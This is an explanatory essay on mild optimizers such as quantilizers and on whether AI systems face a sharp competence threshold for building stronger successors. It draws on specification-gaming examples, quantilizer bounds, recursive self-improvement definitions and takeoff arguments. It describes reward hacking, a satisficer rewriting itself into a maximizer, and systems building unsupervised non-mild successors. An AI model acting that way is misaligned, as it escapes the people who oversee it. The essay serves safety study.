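# Is There a Sharp Competence Threshold for AI Systems Building Stronger Successors?

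## Mild optimizers and the successor problem

A mild optimizer is an AI system designed to pursue its objective only to a limited degree instead of as far as possible. AI safety researchers study such systems because human-written objectives nearly always leave something out, and a system that pushes hard on an incomplete objective tends to produce outcomes where the omission matters. A known weakness of mild optimizers is that they may still build systems that are not mild. For now, lack of ability prevents this. A system too weak to build a stronger successor, meaning a new or modified AI system more capable than the one that built or helped build it, will not build one, whatever rule it uses to choose its actions. How long that protection lasts depends on how the inability ends. It could end at a competence threshold, a level of ability below which a system cannot build a stronger successor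 and above which it can, or it could end gradually, as AI does more of the work of making better AI.

### Maximizers and imperfect objectives

A maximizer is a system that picks the action that scores highest on its objective. In the standard model, the objective is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and an action's score is the average utility the maximizer expects from it.

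Problems arise when a maximizer's utility function covers only part of what its operators care about. For example, a maximizer tasked with making money on the stock market would not avoid crashing the market, because its utility function doesn't penalize a crash. This example comes from *New paper* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI, announced work by its researcher Jessica Taylor.

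Small versions of the same failure are easy to find in existing systems, and Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lists several. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners got its best score by driving in a small circle and hitting one boost over and over, without finishing the race. Simulated creatures that an evolutionary algorithm rewarded for speed grew large legs and fell over. Others gained free energy by exploiting errors in the physics simulator. Kosoy (2018), in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, uses the term "extremal Goodhart" for the general pattern, in which aggressive optimization of a stand-in for the real goal is likely to lead outside the domain where the stand-in is useful. A high score is usually a good sign among ordinary actions, because the designers had those in mind. But the highest-scoring action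 is often far from ordinary, and a more capable system is better at finding it.

Mild optimization is an attempt to stop short of that point. *Mild optimization*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, gives the example of a system whose task is to paint one car pink. A mild system paints the car and stops, rather than going on to fill the galaxies with pink cars.

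A modest-looking objective is not enough to make a system a mild optimizer. Suppose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A maximizer can never be quite certain that a pink car exists, so it still prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, and turning all reachable matter into pink cars may raise the chance slightly further. Satisficing is a better approach. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with an expected utility of at least 0.95. This rule allows the system to paint one car and stop, but it also allows the system to turn all reachable matter into pink cars, because that plan's expected utility is well above 0.95.

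### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Taylor's proposal, in "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", adds some information about which actions are normal. This information comes from a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each action and is often modelled on what humans would do. A quantilizer is a mild optimizer that ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones until they make up a share q of the base probability, and draws one of them at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 0.1, it draws from the top 10% of the distribution. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer limited to actions with nonzero base probability.

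The safety guarantee follows from the arithmetic of that draw. Write D(a) for the base probability of an action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Actions below the cut get Q(a) = 0. The actions above it have a total base probability of q, so to make their new probabilities add up to one the quantilizer divides each by q, which gives Q(a) = D(a)/q. An action that straddles the cut gets whatever probability remains, and this is never more than D(a)/q. So for every action:

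Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If a human would choose an action once in a billion times and q = 0.01, the quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most one in ten million, however high it scores. A maximizer would take the same action with certainty if it scored highest.

The bound on each action's probability also limits expected harm, which is the sum of each action's probability times the harm it would do. The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. The main attraction is that nobody has to specify the harm in advance, since the unforeseen harms are the ones missing from the utility function. Taylor also proved that quantilization gets the most expected utility of any strategy that satisfies this bound.

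The guarantee limits risk only relative to the base distribution, though, so a hundredfold increase that may be acceptable when the base risk is tiny may not be when it is an ordinary human risk. Carey derived a lower bound on performance for cases where the written objective never understates true performance and overstates it by at most k on average across the human demonstrations. The quantilizer's expected true performance is then at least its expected score minus k/q. If the objective can also understate performance without limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee.

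Carey then tried the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty objectives: a car on a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game. In all three, the agents that optimized fully scored high on the faulty objective but did poorly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better than those agents. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, the quantilizers did clearly better on the hopping robot at q = 0.01 and somewhat worse on the other two tasks. These results support the case against full optimization more strongly than the case for quantilizers over imitation.

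Building a quantilizer for serious work is harder. A commenter on the forum post *Explained Simply Quantilizers* suggested using a language model as the base distribution, taken before any reinforcement learning (training by reward), and picking from the best of many sampled answers, but expected the performance to be too poor in practice. Hitting the top fraction q once also takes about 1/q samples on average, so a setting of one in a million needs about a million samples. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* likewise argues that the method needs a lot of computation for the advantage gained, and an exchange in the 2026 newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, still treats how to train a quantilizer as an open question. The bound also applies to one decision at a time and loosens when a system makes many decisions in a row.

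### Why mildness need not carry over to a successor

Concern about successors began with satisficers. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can reach its goal very easily by turning itself into a maximizer. A maximizer of a given utility function always makes the choice with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes does not, so expected utility is at least as high with the maximizer. If the satisficer's original plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is the easier way to meet its threshold.

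Armstrong credits a reader with this example. A satisficer that aims for an expected nine paperclips enters a game show. A coin toss decides whether it gets eight paperclips or goes on to a final round, where the host offers nine and then, if it refuses, ten. As a satisficer it would accept the nine, so before the toss it can expect (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below its target. As a maximizer it would hold out for the ten and could expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. It can therefore meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer.

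Several readers objected that the argument depends on a loose definition. If the utility function itself includes the cut-off, so that paperclips beyond the ninth add no value, the system gains nothing by changing. Armstrong answered that such a system is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function. That seems right, and the pink-car case shows that bounding utility does not keep behaviour modest. Even if a satisficer gains nothing from the change, the danger remains as long as its rule permits it to change.

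Other commenters on Armstrong's post pointed out that a satisficer with no access to its own code could build a maximizer instead. One of them, citing an essay from 2009, warned of a "maximising resource-gathering minion" that carries on unsupervised after its builder has what it needs. According to *Mild optimization*, satisficing is reflectively consistent, because a satisficer can approve of building another satisficer, but not reflectively stable, because the same rule also approves of building a maximizer.

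Quantilizers do better here. The plan "hand the job to a maximizer" may score very well, but a quantilizer chooses it with at most 1/q times its base probability. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid this plan if it is very unlikely under the base distribution, even though a maximizer would score higher on the quantilizer's own utility function. The same bound applies to the total probability of any set of actions, including the set of all ways to build a maximizer.

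Still, the formula depends only on an action's base probability, its rank by score and q, not on whether the system being built is mild. The only protection against successors is therefore their rarity in the base distribution, and they may not be rare. Suppose the base distribution imitates engineers at an AI company, and one in 200 of their plans is to train a stronger model. If all those plans are in the top 1% by score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses one of them half the time, so the guarantee holds but is of little use.

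Hard tasks make this worse. When a task can't be done by ordinary means, most of the few plans in the base distribution that achieve it may involve building a powerful new system. The forum discussion of *The murderous shortcut*, a toy model of how dangerous plans come to be chosen, makes the more general point that if most plans that meet the specification are unsafe, a quantilizer that draws from them is unsafe too.

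Designers would want a measure of mildness that counts the optimizing done by whatever the system builds. *Mild optimization* says that building a second system that optimizes hard should not count as a mild solution, even if it takes the first system little effort, though building an equally mild one could. The article calls reflective stability the key subproblem of the field but offers no rule that achieves it.

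### Inability as a protection

While no such rule exists, a system's inability to build a stronger successor gives some protection. The chance that one decision leads to a stronger successor is the chance that the system tries, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Quantilizing limits the first factor to D/q, where D is now the base probability of all such attempts together, and inability limits the second. In the case of the imitated engineers, where the first factor is a half, a success rate of one in a million brings the total down to one in two million. If the success rate is zero, the total is zero whether the system is a quantilizer, a satisficer or a maximizer. This protection doesn't require a trusted base distribution or an agreed definition of mildness, so it would still hold if the designers had got both wrong.

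Inability protects against less than this may suggest. A mild system could switch off its own mildness without any skill at AI research, since taking the top-ranked option is as easy as taking a random one from near the top. The result would be a maximizer about as capable as the original, which is a real hazard that inability does not prevent. It rules out only a maximizer with more powerful search than the original system, where gaps in the objective would be more dangerous.

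Building a successor takes many steps, and people and AI systems share the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the making of a leading model into research and engineering. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Engineers write the code, set up the computing infrastructure and oversee the training. Training begins with a long initial run, followed by post-training, which refines the model for particular tasks and lets it use more computing power when it answers. Gains increasingly come from post-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a stronger successor can be a reworked version of an existing model. Developers then evaluate the model's capabilities and safety before releasing it. AI already helps at most of these steps. Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote more than 80% of the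 code that the company merged in May 2026, and an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws. In research, Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. In one project from April 2026, Claude agents designed every experiment themselves, though humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. People at the company still had the advantage in deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

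Anthropic said in June that AI could not yet design and develop its successor without humans. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that Clark, who wrote for the company on the subject, expected that this could change "in the near future".

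## What a sharp threshold could mean

People who expect AI to build its own successors may have any of several events in mind. One system might become able to do the whole job alone. Improvements might start to compound from one round of research to the next. AI might take over the last human task in AI research. Or capability might jump within a few months, whatever the cause. Each of these can happen without the others, though discussions of recursive self-improvement (AI making better AI) often treat them as one event. They also don't all matter equally for a mild optimizer.

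### Four separate claims

To pass a competence threshold, a single system has to build a stronger successor without help from people or other AI systems. An exact definition also has to specify a budget and a success rate. A system that fails with one rented computer might succeed with a large data centre by trying thousands of training methods that it lacks the skill to choose between. A weak system may also occasionally succeed by luck, so the definition has to require something like success in at least half of its attempts.

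A feedback threshold is a property of a whole research process, including its people, computers and models. Each improvement in AI makes later research more productive, but it also uses up one of the easier discoveries. Feedback strength measures the balance between these effects, and its critical value is one. At a strength of 0.5, an extra improvement leads to half as much improvement in the next round, then a quarter, and the effect dies away. At 1.5, the effect grows by half each round. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this loop mathematically and concludes that crossing the threshold depends on how the loop works and need not happen at any particular level of model capability.

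Full research automation is the point at which AI can do every task in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar concept, "R&D automatability", as AI's ability to make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, autonomously and at equal cost. The paper distinguishes this from actual automation, since slow adoption or regulation could keep people in research jobs that AI could do. Because of the cost condition, a system that could do all the research at a hundred times the cost of human staff would not meet the definition, though it might be well above the competence threshold.

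A sharp threshold could mean a sudden rise in capability over calendar time, whatever its cause. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion more narrowly, as a dramatic acceleration that is driven by AI and compresses years of advances into months or less.

### How the four come apart

Suppose a system with an ability score of 100 builds a successor that scores 110. The successor faces harder problems and adds only 4 points, and the next system adds 1.6. If each gain is 40% of the one before, scores never pass 117. The first system was above the competence threshold, but the feedback was too weak to keep the process going. The forum post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on systems that "fizzle out" like this, making a few improvements before stalling.

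*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI agents, describes an experiment with a research system called MetaRSI-v1. The system gained 26.2 points over five rounds when it used an updated method for improving itself, compared with 20.7 points without the update, but the gain per round declined in both cases. The experiment was too small, at five rounds on a limited budget, to show what a larger effort would achieve. It does show that a system can get better at improving itself without its progress speeding up.

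Compounding can also happen when no system is competent alone. A laboratory might have models write and test the code while people choose the experiments and discard misleading results. Each new model would let the same staff find improvements faster, and those improvements would go into the next model. The laboratory's feedback strength could exceed one even if the model on its own would waste its computing power on bad ideas. Anthropic describes a future in which efficiency gains compound while humans still set research directions and judge results, and said in June that its evidence pointed toward such a future.

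Burtsev therefore counts human researchers as part of the system. A model's contributions can feed back strongly even with people heavily involved, as long as they check the work and use it efficiently, while a highly autonomous model may feed back weakly if its work fails evaluation or never reaches the next model. Laboratories also learn from each other's papers, software and former employees. In Burtsev's model, a group of laboratories can cross the feedback threshold together when each one would be below it alone, so tests of a single model or company could miss the crossing.

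Full automation doesn't guarantee compounding either. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an automated laboratory may still slow down if new ideas become harder to find or if an input such as computing power is scarce. Full automation also doesn't require one system that can do everything. One model could propose experiments, another could write the code and a third could judge the results, even if none could do the others' work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also stresses that recursive improvement need not mean one AI rewriting itself.

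A system could also cross the competence threshold well before it can automate everything a leading laboratory does. It might only need to train an existing model further by following a published recipe.

Finally, capability can jump for reasons unrelated to AI's ability to do research. A company might open a data centre ten times as large as its old one, train a much bigger model by the same methods and get two years' worth of progress in a single release, without any help from AI. In Burtsev's basic model, more computing power, money or researchers can speed up progress without changing whether improvements compound. A steep rise in test scores is therefore weak evidence of a feedback threshold.

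### Two senses of "sharp"

Any of the first three thresholds could be sharp in ability, meaning that a small increase makes the difference, or sharp in time, meaning that the change happens quickly. These two senses are easy to confuse because ability usually rises with time, but the time needed to cross a range of ability depends on both the width of the range and the speed of progress.

Suppose a system's chance of building a stronger successor climbs from 1% to 99% as its ability rises from 100 to 124 on some scale. If new models gain 12 points a year, the climb takes two years. If progress becomes ten times faster, the climb takes about ten weeks, even though the relationship between ability and success is as gradual as before. Now suppose the whole climb happens between 100 and 101. It takes a month at 12 points a year, but two years if progress slows to half a point a year.

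Chan and colleagues give a more realistic example of a gradual rise that becomes very fast. They assume full automation, no shortage of computing power or data, and returns to research in line with central estimates from past AI progress. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before, so the ninth takes only about two weeks. After roughly 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and what would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five weeks. The curve has no break, but if the assumptions hold, AI systems still pass through a wide range of ability in weeks.

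*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* similarly distinguishes "discontinuous" from "fast" progress. Progress is discontinuous only if it switches to a new mode of growth, visible as a step in capability or in its rate of change, whereas fast progress needs only one steep curve. A reader objected that the distinction depends on scale, because any event looks continuous when viewed closely enough, while on an evolutionary timescale the path from pointed sticks to superhuman AI is almost instant. The author replied that the useful question is whether events continue an existing trend, which makes the distinction better suited to predicting the future than to describing the past.

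The objection seems right about curves in general, but here the gap in ability between one model and the next is a natural unit. If the ability to build a stronger successor emerges over a range much wider than that gap, developers will see models that partly succeed and can study them. If the range is narrower than the gap, one model may fail completely and the next may succeed. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* similarly argues that a weaker system probably can't supervise a stronger one across a discontinuity, but that supervision in small steps could work even during very fast progress, as long as the steps exist.

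### Competing definitions of recursive self-improvement

Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ mainly in how much AI must do and in what must improve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the broadest definition, which covers everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also requires only that AI helps with its own research and development, leading to improved systems that can help even more. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously.

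Liu and colleagues instead call self-improvement recursive only when the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, itself gets better. A system that produces a stronger successor every month by the same fixed procedure would not qualify, even with no human involved. Their usage is close to an older one by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve.

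Because of this inconsistency, Cunningham and colleagues base their analysis on self-sustaining acceleration instead, meaning AI progress that speeds up with no growth in human researchers or computing hardware. This happens above the feedback threshold, and the definition doesn't specify how many people take part. The table applies five of these definitions to two of the cases above.

| Source and term | One system builds a stronger successor alone, then the line stalls | People and AI together make gains that compound |
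|---|---|---|
| Ord: recursive self-improvement | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic: recursive self-improvement | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues: recursive self-improvement | Only if the improver got better | Only if the improver gets better |
| Cunningham and colleagues: self-sustaining acceleration | No | Yes, if it needs no growth in staff or hardware |
| Chan and colleagues: intelligence explosion | No | Only if years of advances fit into months |

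The meaning of "intelligence explosion" is no more settled. Cunningham and colleagues define it as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which is a property of certain equations. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. An interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), defined the term for its participants as AI building ever better AI, faster each time, resulting in exponential growth. Yet for Cunningham and colleagues, steady exponential growth is only the borderline case, because its growth rate never rises. Chan and colleagues use a definition that depends on calendar time. They treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion driven by software alone, and they admit that it is tricky to say exactly what counts as an explosion.

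The same mixture appears in company safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "Critical" threshold at which the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework equates recursive self-improvement with fully automated AI research, but a model can meet the definition in either of two ways. It can be a superhuman research agent, or it can produce a new generation of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

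A laboratory of people with excellent tools might pass the speed test without full automation, and a fully automated laboratory might fail it. Accepting either sign is sensible for a safety rule because it catches more of the dangerous cases, but it is less useful as a definition. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* also argues that the framework doesn't define "generational improvement" or "several months".

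A threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) was ambiguous in a different way. It applied to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the overall rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April the company clarified that it meant the overall rate. Doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress if they have no more computing power for their experiments.

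### Which threshold matters for a mild optimizer

For a mild optimizer acting alone, the competence threshold matters most, because building one stronger maximizer is enough to be dangerous. That is true even if the maximizer can't build a stronger successor and the mild optimizer can't do most AI research. So evidence that feedback is weak, or that people still do important research tasks, gives little reassurance about a system with a large budget and no supervision.

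Sharpness in ability matters because it determines how much warning developers get from slightly weaker systems. Sharpness in time matters less for a system that stays the same, since the passage of time alone doesn't bring it closer to the threshold. It can still get closer if someone gives it more computing power or better tools, or if other people publish an easier way to build a successor.

A mild optimizer employed in a research organization, by contrast, can help build a stronger successor long before it could build one alone, because its human and AI colleagues supply the skills it lacks. How much it contributes depends on research automation, and the feedback threshold affects how quickly those contributions lead to much more capable systems. Full automation also matters because, until then, the work needs people at some point, and they have a chance to notice that the next system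 is not mild.

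## The argument for a critical threshold

The idea that machines need a critical level of complexity or intelligence before they can build better machines goes back to the first years of electronic computing. Later writers often cite the early versions of this idea together, but those versions concern different abilities: copying oneself, generating ideas and designing machines. Of these, only the ability to design machines would be necessary for a mild optimizer to build a stronger successor.

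### Automata, atomic piles and ultraintelligent machines

The oldest of these versions is in a December 1949 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann, published posthumously in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He began with two beliefs that seem obvious but contradict each other. Living things produce offspring as complex as themselves and, over evolutionary time, more complex. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of the product as well as rules for building it. If so, each generation of machines must be simpler than the one before.

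Von Neumann resolved the conflict by designing a machine that reproduces itself. It floats among an unlimited supply of simple parts and carries a tape that describes a machine. One unit copies the tape, another builds whatever the tape describes, and a controller runs the two in turn and attaches a copy of the tape to the finished product. If the tape describes these three units, the product is a copy of the original, including its tape. The tape can also describe an extra device, and offspring inherit any random change to that part of the tape, much as organisms inherit mutations.

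Von Neumann concluded from this that machines with fewer than some minimum number of parts can build only machines simpler than themselves. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of part. He said that above this minimum the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each machine producing others more capable than itself.

Von Neumann's design shows only that a machine can build its equal. Building a better machine requires a better description, which his machine could write only by accident. He also admitted that nobody knew how to define or measure complication. His idea that machines below the threshold can build only simpler ones doesn't hold for AI, because even a weak program can copy itself exactly if it has permission to copy files. Like von Neumann's machine, a weak program lacks the ability to write a better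 description.

In reply to Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what we tell it to do, Turing (1950) compared minds to atomic piles, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a pile below the critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds were subcritical, producing on average less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few could turn one idea into a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him "very definitely" subcritical. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical but did not claim to have shown that one could, and he described the passage as one of two "recitations tending to produce belief". His chain reaction takes place within a single mind, and a mind that can turn one idea into a theory is not necessarily able to build another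 mind.

Good (1965) introduced machine design into the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. A machine that met this very demanding definition would certainly be a better machine designer than the people who built it, but a much weaker machine might be good enough. Until an ultraintelligent machine existed, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines in very close partnership.

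Good also suggested that the step from human ability to ultraintelligence might be small. B. V. Bowden argued on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if such a machine were possible, it was "fairly probable" that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. Developers would then have little warning, because a single budget increase could take them from a human-level machine to an ultraintelligent one. Good gave no calculation to support the factor of two.

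### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

The modern argument took shape in late 2008, when the economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky debated the future of AI in blog posts. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, published that December, Yudkowsky asked what happens when a process that is good at improving other processes starts to improve itself. He expected it either to flatline or to "FOOM", his word for explosive growth. People had so far improved computers using brains that stayed much the same. If the improving computers did the research instead, each gain would change the speed of the next one, and he thought it would be odd for progress to keep its old exponential pace. Steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

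Yudkowsky wrote in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that real progress would include too many jumps, bottlenecks and insights for anyone to predict its course quantitatively. A commenter replied that, if so, he could not call the soft path unlikely either. The objection is a good one, because judging the soft path unlikely requires knowing how likely different laws of diminishing returns are. The soft path also includes more than exact exponential growth, since growth that speeds up or slows down only a little per round could look steady for years.

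In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the size of these returns as an open problem, which he introduced by describing the first man-made critical nuclear reaction, at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. The important number is the neutron multiplication factor k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. Each time Enrico Fermi's team pulled a control rod out another six inches, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. After a further pull of twelve inches, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team stopped the reaction 28 minutes later, which would be about a 16,000-fold increase.

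At that point k was only 1.0006. Growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came from the later breakdown of fission products instead of directly from fission. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same 16,000-fold increase would have taken 1.4 seconds. In AI research, the equivalent of this delay is the generation time, which is how long an improvement in AI takes to lead to better AI research.

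Yudkowsky used k to describe three possible futures. If k is below one, AI self-improvement dies out. If it is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up growth across the whole economy, a view he attributed to Hanson. If it is well above one and the gains return quickly, a system can improve its own software and take over more hardware without waiting for new chip factories. He stressed that the pile was a simple starting point, not an argument by analogy. Fermi had a theory that predicted which layer of uranium would make the pile critical, but nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence.

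In the terms used earlier, k is closest to feedback strength. Yudkowsky asked about both a single AI and a global population of AIs, but his explosive scenario follows one system that becomes able to improve itself. The scenario therefore merges the competence threshold with the feedback threshold.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) marks two points in AI development. The post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes the "human baseline" as the point where AI can do every cognitive task that a human can, and the "crossover" as the point where AI does most of the work of improving itself. According to the post, Bostrom's diagram shows a sudden change in the rate of progress at each point. But a majority share has no special effect by itself. Suppose people contribute 100 units of improvement a month and AI's contribution rises from 98 to 102. AI now does most of the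 work, but the total has risen by only about 2%. A jump would require something else to change at the same moment.

### The argument in premises

Taken together, these texts suggest an argument with four premises:

- Some ability, or combination of abilities, gates the design of stronger systems.
- Systems that lack it contribute little to building stronger ones.
- Once a system has it, each successor designs the next at least as well as its own builder designed it.
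- The difficulty of further improvement does not rise faster than the ability of the systems working on it.

If all four premises are true, AI's own contribution to progress stays small until a system acquires the gating ability. Improvement then continues until it meets some outside limit. Even if the last two premises were false, a narrow gate would be enough to make a mild optimizer suddenly able to build stronger successors.

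### Whether one ability gates the rest

AI research draws on many skills. Even if no single skill is decisive, there could be a critical threshold if the work requires all of them at once. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses a list of missing abilities from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, including cumulative learning and managing one's own mental activity. It considers a hypothetical system that is good at everything on the list except managing its mental activity. According to the post, Paul Christiano would expect this system to be reasonably capable, while researchers at MIRI would expect it to be much less capable because the weak ability would hold back the others.

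MIRI could be right about a threshold even if every skill improves smoothly, because a modest gain in reliability at each step can turn almost certain failure at a long task into likely success. Suppose that building a successor takes 100 steps and that one mistake ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of its attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37%, and at 99.9% in 90%.

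Engineers test their work and fix what fails, so they can succeed with less skill. If the system with 95% reliability catches and corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective reliability rises to 99.5% per step, and it succeeds in about 61% of attempts. The outcome then depends heavily on how well the system notices mistakes, so the critical threshold could be in its ability to check work. But tests, other models and human reviewers can also do that checking for it.

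A gate could also be a single discovery. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, considers the possibility that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, whose discovery would bring a sudden large gain. AI Impacts found this argument weak. Society has discovered many simple things, but large jumps in technology are rare, so one would need a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple.

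### Humans and chimpanzees

The best-known evidence for a threshold is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that the gap between the two species, which share 95% of their DNA, "lightly suggests a critical threshold", as if general intelligence were a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added".

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares human and chimpanzee brains in more detail. Both have the same main structures, including a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra engineering module that would explain how they reached the moon. There are some differences in wiring, and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but the main difference in gross anatomy is that human brains are three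 or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains became bigger and better gradually, yet a huge difference in ability between the two species opened up quickly by evolutionary standards. The page concludes that the same can probably happen with AI.

The page does not identify the decisive change. It might have been communication, abstract thought or a mixture of factors that all had to be good enough. The equivalent for AI could be different, because language models had some knowledge of language and science from the start. The page lists long-term memory and continuous learning among the possible missing pieces. The book's central warning doesn't depend on any of this, since the page says that AI would be just as dangerous if it surpassed people slowly.

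A three- or fourfold increase in size is small by AI standards. According to the page, models grew about a thousandfold in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, based on an unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size. That is more than six triplings, so developers could pass a size threshold very quickly. But none of those triplings opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans, so size alone is unlikely to be what AI systems are missing.

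*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Christiano's objection that evolution was not selecting mainly for skill with technology all along. If it had been, the comparison between chimpanzees and humans would be strong evidence that tripling a brain's size and adjusting it slightly can greatly increase its power. But chimpanzees survive and reproduce without designing technology, doing science or building up much culture. Evolution had little reason to make them good at these things, so there may have been simple changes, untried for millions of years, that would have helped a great deal. Progress was fast once the human line began to benefit from such abilities. AI developers look for useful abilities on purpose, so they would tend to find the easy improvements early.

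AI Impacts makes the same objection and adds that human success may come more from groups than from individuals. Language lets people share inventions, so a human with only slightly better abilities than an ape could inherit the discoveries of thousands of others. If so, the moon landing is weak evidence of how much one brain gains from being larger. AI Impacts also doubts that extra hardware would bring a sudden gain, because if it were a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using a lot of it. The group would take the comparison more seriously if individual humans proved radically better than apes at particular mental tasks, especially those that evolution had been selecting for.

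Yudkowsky has since made a more careful claim about brain size. In *New report*, the post announcing his 2013 paper, he wrote that the growth of hominid brains is evidence that extra brain size brought increasing returns in evolutionary fitness, probably because brain wiring had improved. He no longer treated that growth as a direct measure of how intelligence increases with brain size. This claim holds up better against Christiano's objection, but it is less informative about technology because evolutionary fitness differs from engineering skill.

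How well Christiano's objection applies to AI depends on what developers train for. Early language models were trained to predict text, and any skill at AI research was a by-product. Chimpanzees were in a fairly similar position, so a small change to these models could have brought out a lot of unused ability. Large laboratories now invest heavily in systems that improve their own prompts, tools, memory and weights. The more directly they train for AI research, the less likely it is that everyone has missed a large, easy gain. The comparison with chimpanzees still shows that many small changes can produce a large gap, but it is weak evidence that AI research has its own threshold.

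### A proposed introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can introspect, meaning simulate its own operation well enough to find what to change. They see introspection as the counterpart of self-reproduction in von Neumann's theory.

The mathematics relies on Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result from the theory of computation. The theorem guarantees that, for any computable rule that turns one program's code into another's, some program behaves exactly like the program the rule makes from its code. A program can therefore work on a complete copy of its own code. Zhang and colleagues use this to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result, rewrites its code accordingly and hands control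 to the new version.

They prove that such a program can turn itself into any other program in a finite number of rewrites, and that every version before the last is still a working introspective program. It can replace any part of itself, including the part that does the rewriting. They also prove a converse, that a finite program that can compute and make any chosen edit to any part of itself, and still do so afterwards, must contain a description of itself and the machinery to expand it. A third theorem shows that no general procedure can decide whether a rewrite is an improvement.

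Two further theorems connect the construction to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. With a suitable evaluator and search method, the construction makes rewrites equivalent to the Gödel machine's, and Schmidhuber's proof that each rewrite is optimal also applies to it. This requires a consistent set of axioms and a formally stated utility function.

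The results depend on strong assumptions. The self-simulation must stop after a fixed number of steps, and the evaluation and rewriting rules must always produce an answer. The converse also assumes that the program is self-contained, meaning nobody supplies it with its own code, and that it computes its own changes instead of changing at random.

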